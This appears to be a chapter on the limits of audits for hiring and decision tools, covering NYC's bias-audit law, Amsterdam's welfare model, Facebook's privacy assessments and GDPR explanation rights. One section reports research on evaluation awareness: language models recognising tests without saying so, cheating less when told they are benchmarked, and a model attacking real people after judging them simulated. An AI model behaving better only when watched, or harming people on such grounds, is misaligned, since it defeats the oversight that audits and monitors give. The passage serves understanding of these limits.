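Before using the software in a case, a laboratory has to test it. A main purpose is to find the software's operational range, the kinds of sample it can analyse acceptably. For example, results become less reliable as the number of contributors rises or the amount of DNA falls. The standard ASB 018, published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. Jin and colleagues compared five public test reports with the standard. They treat the tests as audits, although the laboratories carried them out themselves.

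All five could count as compliant, yet none did what the standard's drafters intended. The drafters wanted laboratories to restrict their use of the software wherever it had failed in testing. The reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. The drafters also wanted laboratories to test the whole process, including the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a sample, but the reports mainly measured the software. They also left out details outsiders would need to verify their claims. Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard, which leaves important concepts undefined and sometimes requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" an issue.

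The study shows that compliance can hide the fact that a laboratory has set no limit on the software's use. Federal courts have sometimes excluded the software's results because a sample fell outside the range the laboratory had established. If a laboratory never sets a range, a judge has no such limit to apply. With only five reports, the study can't show how common the problems it found are, and it doesn't show that the software gave a wrong answer in any criminal case.

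A standard for hiring tools could easily have the same weakness. A developer can satisfy a requirement to "consider" regional accents by writing that it considered them. The employer should therefore read the standard alongside the report to see what the auditors had to do. It can still rely on the tests the report describes, and use them to set the conditions in which it will use the tool. If the auditors used clear recordings of fluent English speakers applying for office jobs, the employer should treat poor recordings, less fluent speakers and warehouse jobs as untested. It could send those applications to a recruiter until somebody tests the tool on them.

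### When a model may recognise the test

Pymetrics used models that turn the results of games into a score, and they do the same calculation whether or not anyone is auditing them. Large language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. If the developer built its screening tool on one, the tool's good behaviour in an audit may be a poor guide to how it behaves with real applicants.

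These models often don't say when they have recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Auditors who search a model's answers for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases.

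Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a consistent finding in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it.

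But models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six of the models they studied at OpenAI, comparing safety tests with similar real use in which the models were carrying out long tasks and had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a false one shifted its performance in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use, which suggests that some models fail because they misunderstand what the testers want.

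So an employer can't correct for test awareness by marking every result down by a fixed amount. Developers could help by publishing how much test awareness changes each model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to decide how much to trust a pass.

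Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it believed nothing was real. A developer should not dismiss a failed audit just because its model had guessed it was being tested.

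Monitoring a model in use can catch some problems that a test misses, but this is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report, based on the institute's testing, that many of the properties that let people detect misbehavior by AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

A screening tool is easier to monitor than an agent working alone for hours, because it does one narrow job and records a score for every applicant. Before buying a tool built on a language model, the employer can ask the auditors to test it with real past applications, formatted exactly as the tool normally receives them, so that there is little to distinguish the test from ordinary use. Once the tool is in use, the employer can calculate impact ratios for each job every month from its own decisions, and have a recruiter reread a random sample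 of rejected applications without seeing the scores. If those results are much worse than the auditors', the employer should trust its own records and stop using the tool until someone can explain the difference.

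## What happened when New York City required hiring audits

Most audits of hiring tools are voluntary, but New York City made them compulsory with Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in late 2021 and the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. So far, researchers have learned more from it about how employers respond to such a law than about whether hiring has become fairer.

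### What the law requires

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the agency that enforces the law, explains what an employer must do before using such a tool for a job in the city:

- Make sure that an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.
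- Publish a summary of the results, including how many people the tool assessed whose sex or race is unknown.
- Give candidates who live in the city 10 business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

The law makes the employer, not the developer, responsible for all of this. A developer may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is still responsible for making sure one took place. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its boundaries but not developers based elsewhere. The duty therefore falls on employers, who usually can't inspect the software or its training data.

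The law sets no score that a tool must reach, and it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though doing so may break other laws against discrimination. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and rejected applicants can't sue under this law. Complying therefore fulfils a duty to measure, publish and notify. If the employer in the screening case were in New York, it could comply fully and still reject people for their regional accents, which the audit doesn't have to cover.

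### Checking 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job-seeker might. Many of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. Wright and colleagues checked what the students found and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

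Wright and colleagues do not treat the missing audits as breaches. When no audit can be found on an employer's website, the employer might not use a tool the law covers, might have concluded that the law doesn't apply to it, or might never have heard of the law. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have decided to withhold the audit, or have posted it somewhere obscure. They call this "null compliance": outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

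The difficulty comes mainly from how the city defined "substantially assist or replace". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human decisions. The employer in the screening case rejects its lowest group on the score alone, so the law would cover its tool. If a recruiter instead read every application and gave the score the same weight as the CV, the same tool would probably fall outside the law, and an applicant would have no way of knowing which arrangement the employer used. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

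Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case could cost much more. An employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to risk the fine rather than publish evidence for a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that line, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These findings are consistent with selective publication, but Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't prove it.

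### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than half of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the nine in 386, because one audit can contain many ratios, but it shows that some employers publish unfavourable results.

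Some audits contained almost no information about how the tool treats real people. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and the city has set no requirements for that data. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

A more common problem was that applicants had not stated their race or sex. Auditors leave these people out of the impact ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

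s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Suppose the tool selected 100 of 200 known applicants from group B, 100 more applicants are unknown, and the group selected most often has a selection rate of 55%. The published impact ratio would be 0.91, but the true one could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21. Under the extreme assumption behind the lower limit, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues made the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. An employer can narrow the range considerably by persuading more applicants to answer the question.

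### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe it in some detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which conducts many of the bias audits that employers publish.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had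 broken the law. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither count includes employers that published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that it received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, puts the number at two. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department also asks complainants to name the tool, which applicants who never received a notice probably can't do. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

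In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's then commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to compensate. She described its approach as "education-first".

### What has changed since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help from the city's technology office and checks on whether employers repeat their audits each year. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller's staff had identified. Those refusals matter because an employer that publishes nothing is the least likely to attract a complaint.

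The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has increased the department's budget and staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In autumn 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, but employers still decide whether the law covers them.

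### Audit-washing and ritual

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or irrelevant audit to give a false impression of accountability. Gerchick and colleagues found examples of this. One developer wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently did not state how many applicants were in each group. Another tool's audit used only test data and displayed every result in green. But most of the reports that Wright and colleagues read were just tables with little explanation, and an employer that publishes no audit isn't using one to give a false impression.

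Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, offered an explanation of how audits can fail without anyone being dishonest. *The Audit Society* (1997) examined the rapid spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control rather than its work, and that an audit can reassure people even when nobody is clear about what it has achieved. He described two ways auditing can go wrong. In "decoupling", an organisation sets up a separate department or procedure to satisfy the auditors while its real work continues as before. In "colonisation", the work changes to suit what auditors can measure.

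New York provides some evidence of decoupling. If an employer's lawyers post a table once a year and its recruiters never see it, the audit can't affect whom they reject. One employer published an audit alongside a long disclaimer that the law did not apply to its tool. But employers would have little reason to withhold audits if the results meant nothing, so the audits don't seem to be an empty ritual. At least one company also reported that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them, but nobody has shown that it has reduced discrimination.

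### Whether auditing itself is to blame

Supporters of compulsory audits can argue that New York hardly tried them. Employers could opt out by describing their hiring process differently, and the agency enforcing the law rarely looked for violations. The rules also leave auditors or a standards body to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, criticise the law, including its data requirements and the groups it covers, though their company sells software for complying with it.

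Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it would not make them much better. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small share of the problems they found to breaches of the rules. An auditor can follow the rules and still produce a report that contains almost no information about the employer's own hiring. The city would also need to change what it requires. Wright and colleagues propose defining the law's scope by what a tool does, so that employers could not escape it by claiming to give the tool's score less weight. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all audits in one public place. Employers would then find it much harder to withhold a bad result.

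Power's account suggests a reason to be wary of this defence. He observed that when audits fail, people tend to blame the particular audit and call for more or better auditing, so the failures never count against auditing itself. The defence is only an excuse unless some result could prove it wrong. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports it, because the same audit firms reported more honestly once their incentives changed. New York could test it by closing the gaps in the law and comparing selection rates in successive audits. If employers then published complete audits every year and the disparities stayed the same, auditing would deserve more of the blame.

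### Signs that an audit has become a formality

An employer can look for the same problems in its own audits. Most of these problems can have an innocent explanation, so finding one is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the audit is worthless.

| Sign | What happened in New York | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The figures do not come from real use of the tool | An audit used randomly generated scores | The employer has only just started using the tool |
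| The results match another company's | Several employers posted some identical figures | They pooled their data |
| Most applicants are missing from the calculations | An auditor passed tools although the vast majority of applicants had unknown race or sex | Applicants chose not to answer |
| Earlier results disappear | Employers or auditors posted new reports over old ones at the same web address | The law does not require them to keep old reports online |
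| The auditor never fails anyone | One auditor's published reports contained passes but no fails | Clients withheld the fails |

The clearest sign that an audit is a formality is that no result would change what the employer does. An employer can check for this by having whoever has the authority to suspend the tool write down, before the next audit, which results would lead them to suspend it. If they can't name any, or if nobody has that authority, the audit is a formality even if the auditors do their work well.

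## What privacy, consent and fair treatment require beyond a pass

Suppose the employer avoids all these problems, and a thorough audit of its own use of the tool finds nothing wrong. The rejected applicant may still have a complaint, because there are three arguments that some duties survive any test result:

1. An error rate describes a population, but the right to fair treatment belongs to each person.
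2. An auditor cannot consent to something on another person's behalf.
3. Whoever makes an important decision about a person owes that person reasons and a chance to contest it, and the auditors did not make the decision.

A serious objection to all three is that every institution exposes people to risks they never agreed to. Even when they are careful, doctors miss diseases, courts convict innocent people, and recruiters misread CVs. If everyone had a right never to be treated wrongly, no hospital, court or employer could operate. Perhaps people can claim only a fair procedure, in which the risk of error is reasonable and nobody bears too much of it. An audit is a good way to check for that.

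### Error rates and individual rights

Suppose the screening tool makes a serious mistake with 1% of applicants in every group, and no available method does better. The applicant whose answers it mistranscribed is in that 1%. The employer scored 99 other people correctly, but that doesn't help this applicant, who wanted the employer to judge what they actually said.

A good answer to this is that, before anyone took the test, the employer could not have promised every applicant a correct score. It could and did offer each of them a low risk of error, and the audit is evidence of that.

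But once a mistake comes to light, the employer can't just quote the error rate. A prisoner who can prove their innocence should go free, however rarely the courts convict the wrong person. Courts hear appeals because a fair procedure includes a way to correct its own errors. The reply shows that the applicant has no right to perfect accuracy, but the applicant still has a right to have the employer look at the mistake and correct it where it can.

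The reply also assumes that auditors can establish whether the risk is fairly shared. A Dutch city spent years trying to do that.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can refer it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

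Journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes their account. The city adopted extensive safeguards. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, and used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefit claims, but left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city also assessed the effects on human rights and had an employee check each application that the model flagged.

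The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it for bias in 2022. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model by nationality:

| Question about the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did it flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of the group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
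| Of those who did not need investigating, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flagged, what share did not need investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but on the last one, the model was more often wrong about the Dutch applicants it flagged. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

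No model could have done equally well on every measure. Suppose that half of 1,000 applications from group A need investigating, but only a quarter of 1,000 from group B. In both groups, a model flags 60% of the applications that need investigating and 20% of those that don't. It flags 300 people in group A correctly and 100 wrongly, so a quarter of its flags are mistakes. In group B it flags 150 correctly and 150 wrongly, so half are mistakes. People who did nothing wrong face the same risk of being flagged in either group, but investigators who trust all flags equally will be wrong about flagged people in group B twice as often. To make the flags equally reliable, the city would have to accept different error rates for the two groups. Auditors can calculate these figures, but someone has to decide which inequality matters most, and the people affected are owed an explanation.

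The city corrected the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training, for example by giving less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities whose applications had needed investigating. Non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and afterwards the rates were nearly equal. But the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. No audit can test for bias against every group, because each person belongs to many at once.

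In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to flag Dutch applicants wrongly than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to flag women wrongly than men. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold for flagging too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary use. A low threshold would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction.

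### The Participation Council's objection

More than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, had asked the city to stop. Its members persuaded the city to drop some of the variables, including age, but in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate.

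Better accuracy would weaken that objection but not fully answer it. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, a model that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones. Auditors could confirm every figure, but whether catching 24 people justifies investigating 97 others is a political question that they have no special authority to decide. The city's elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it.

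In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". So the city stopped because the model failed its tests, and never accepted that scoring applicants was wrong in principle. The project's managers had wanted about another year to improve the model, but the Participation Council's objection would have been the same even if they had succeeded.

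The reply about unavoidable risk is strong here. The city's own tests had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals, and the city went back to those caseworkers when it abandoned the model. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" But the comparison helps only a model that does better than caseworkers, and Smart Check did not. If it had halved needless investigations, the applicants it spared would have had good reason to prefer it. The objection in principle would then depend on whether giving everyone a risk score is itself a wrong, even when it leads to fewer home visits, and reasonable people disagree about that.

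### Consent and the Facebook assessments

Consent changes what one person may do to another. Two surgeons might perform the same operation equally well, one with the patient's consent and one without. An inspector could check their technique and look for a signed form, but could not consent on the patient's behalf.

Institutions do many things without consent. Tax inspectors read bank records, and European data protection law allows organisations to use personal data on several grounds besides consent. So the argument applies only where the conduct needs consent to be acceptable, for example because the organisation promised to ask, as Facebook had.

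In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing. An order that became final in 2012 barred it from misrepresenting users' control over their data and required it to get their express consent before overriding their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years. The Daily Herald reports that Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC.

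Meanwhile, anyone who installed an app could also let its developer collect their friends' data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), Facebook relied entirely on that person's permission and did not make developers ask the friends. Friends could block the collection only by finding a separate setting.

A researcher used such an app to collect data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *SEC v. Facebook, Inc* (2019) describes how a surveying firm paid about 270,000 people to take a personality test through the app in 2014. The researcher then gave Cambridge Analytica data on about 30 million American users, roughly 110 for every person who took the test. Later reports put the total at up to 87 million. The transfer broke Facebook's rules and was finished by the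 end of May 2015. Facebook found out in December 2015, and more than 30 of its employees eventually knew, but the company did not acknowledge it publicly until March 2018.

Facebook learned of the transfer during the period PwC's assessment covered, 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018) reports that more than half of the public version's 54 pages were fully redacted, and that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

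PwC tested the controls that Facebook had described. Its opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. In a letter to the FTC about the previous assessment, Facebook (2015) said its programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC also said it had excluded companies that Facebook had bought but still ran separately, except where they used Facebook's controls.

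This approach missed how Facebook treated developers. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook gave developers access to users' data without vetting them, requiring only that they tick a box agreeing to its rules. Users' privacy therefore depended on Facebook punishing developers who broke the rules, but how severely and quickly it did so depended partly on how much money the developer brought in. Facebook had not told PwC about this practice. A tester who checks whether a company has an enforcement procedure can easily miss that the company is more lenient with customers who bring in more money.

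In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Fact Sheet on 2019 FTC Order with Facebook*. The government's case went beyond Cambridge Analytica to include claims about phone numbers and facial recognition. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) called the penalty too small. He pointed out that Facebook had broken the order while PwC was assessing it, and doubted that assessors paid by a company always have the right incentives.

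A better audit might have caught some of these failures. PwC began another assessment while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating. It could not finish, but said it would have found the controls insufficiently effective, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. Under the new order, the assessor must gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on managers' assertions, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the first assessment under these rules, which ran to more than 230 pages, identified "gaps and weaknesses".

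Even a perfect audit, though, would not have given Facebook the friends' consent. It could only have shown the company and the FTC that the consent was missing. Even if a developer had kept the data secure and used it only to improve a game, the friends would still not have agreed. Facebook also could not defend itself by arguing that institutions have to impose some risks, because it could have asked the friends or left their data out.

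Consent is harder to judge in hiring, because an applicant who needs a job may not feel free to refuse. If the only alternative to being recorded is to withdraw, ticking a box is weak evidence of consent. The employer can give applicants more of a choice by offering an ordinary interview. Auditors can then check whether applicants who choose the interview are about as likely to be hired as those who agree to be recorded.

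Consultation can't replace consent either. The description of the article *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024) credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but omits that the council had asked the city to stop. Welfare applicants could hardly have refused to take part anyway. When people can't realistically refuse, the organisation needs a justification other than consent, such as a law that elected representatives have debated and passed.

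### Reasons and the right to contest

The applicant may be the only person who can spot the mistake, because the auditors never heard the applicant's answers and the recruiter never looked at them. If the employer showed the applicant the transcript, the applicant would see immediately that the words were wrong. Giving reasons can therefore help catch errors. It is also a matter of respect, because the employer has used its power over the applicant's prospects and should be prepared to justify that to the applicant as well as to an auditor.

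Employers should answer rejected applicants who ask for an explanation. An employer could object that companies have always rejected people without one, and that writing thousands of personal letters would be expensive, but that is a good objection only to explaining every decision in detail. Even if applicants can claim only a fair procedure, fair procedures usually include a chance to be heard. The duty should also grow with the stakes, so that someone who has lost their income is owed more than someone who was shown the wrong advertisement on a website.

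A right to contest may not make people happy with the system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to it. But the right's main purpose is to get mistakes corrected, and it can do that even for people who distrust the system.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people some of these rights. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express their view, contest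 the decision and have a human review it. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It makes no exception for a system that has passed an audit, and under Article 42(4) even a GDPR certification does not reduce an organisation's responsibility to comply.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice considerably strengthened these rights. One, in 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people for lenders. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the agency could say that it only calculates scores, the lender could say that it doesn't know how they are calculated, and neither would have to explain the result.

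In the second case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer must receive an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge the decision. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles but does not have to disclose its algorithm. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court can examine them in private.

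A useful explanation might tell the applicant that the tool gave most weight to how fully they answered the third question, show them the transcript of that answer, and say whether a fuller answer would have changed the result. A report on impact ratios would not meet this standard, and a page of code would not help most people.

The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would loosen what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. Companies could, for example, have relied on the contract exception even when a person was able to make the decision. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council of the European Union, which represents member governments, left the proposal out of its first compromise draft, circulated in February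 2026. Because that draft was only a negotiating text, employers should check the current wording.

The EU's AI Act will also require employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them. According to Digital Policy Alert, negotiators agreed in May 2026 to set a fixed starting date for this duty, which is now December 2027 for hiring tools.

### Who must explain a score

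In the Austrian case, the phone company turned the customer away, but the legal duty to explain the score fell on the company that had calculated it. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* notes that the dispute reached the EU court because the City of Vienna was enforcing an order against Dun & Bradstreet. Developers of hiring tools may therefore owe explanations too, not only the companies that use them.

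The answer depends on who controls the use of the data. The GDPR calls an organisation a controller if it decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor if it acts only on a controller's instructions. Although neither ruling was about hiring, both would probably apply to a screening tool as follows.

| Arrangement | Who explains the score | What the employer explains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the tool on the employer's instructions | The employer, using information from the developer | The score, the cut-off and the rejection |
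| The developer scores people for its own purposes and sells the scores, and the employer relies heavily on them | The developer, because its score may itself be an automated decision | Its own cut-off and its decision to reject the applicant |
| The score is a minor factor in a recruiter's decision | Article 22 probably does not apply, though the applicant can still ask for their data | What the recruiter considered, if the employer wants to treat the applicant fairly |

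The employer in the screening case rejects its lowest group on the score alone, so it makes an automated decision under either of the first two arrangements. It must explain its own part in that decision and can't just refer the applicant to the developer.

The employer may struggle to explain the score, however. Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions it received or the thresholds that applied that day. If the developer has updated the tool since the applicant used it, the score may be impossible to reconstruct. The employer's contract should therefore require the developer to record these details, keep them for as long as applicants can challenge a decision, and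 hand them over within days.

### What the employer still owes the applicant

Even after a good audit, the employer owes the rejected applicant several things. The GDPR gives legal force to some of them in the European Union. Elsewhere they may be only moral duties, but a decent employer can perform all of them at little cost:

- **A true answer to the question "why?"** The employer should tell the applicant that it rejected them because their score was below its cut-off, what the score was based on, and that nobody read the application.
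- **A look at the evidence.** The applicant should be able to see the transcript and the other information that the tool used about them.
- **A chance to dispute it.** If the applicant shows that the transcript is wrong, someone with the authority to change the result should assess what they actually said.
- **A remedy.** If the correct score would have earned an interview, the employer should offer one. If the posts are filled, it should offer a place in the next round and pay any compensation that the law requires.
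- **Respect for the limits of their consent.** The employer should use the recordings only for the purpose the applicant agreed to, and make sure that the developer does the same. An applicant who agreed to be assessed for a job has not agreed to help train the developer's next product.
- **A justification for using the tool.** The employer should be able to explain why it scores people on video answers and phone games at all, and why it thinks the benefits are worth the mistakes.

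The employer should also look for other applicants affected by the same fault. If the tool mistranscribed one applicant's speech because of their accent, it probably did the same to others who never wrote back.

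## Keeping a person answerable for the decision

An employer needs its staff to check a transcript or reopen a rejection. If nobody has this job, a rejected applicant's email may pass between the recruiter, the lawyers and the developer until the applicant gives up. So the employer has to name people who will answer for the tool, and it can fairly hold them responsible only for what they were in a position to do.

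### Approving, reviewing and stopping

Suppose the employer's human resources director approves the purchase of the screening tool, a recruiter reviews individual applications, and an operations manager monitors the results and can switch the tool off. The developer needs people in similar roles, except that its approver decides whether to release the product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these roles. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong, and one "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. A promise of "human oversight" commits a company to very little unless it specifies which of these roles the company means.

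| Role | Information | Competence | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
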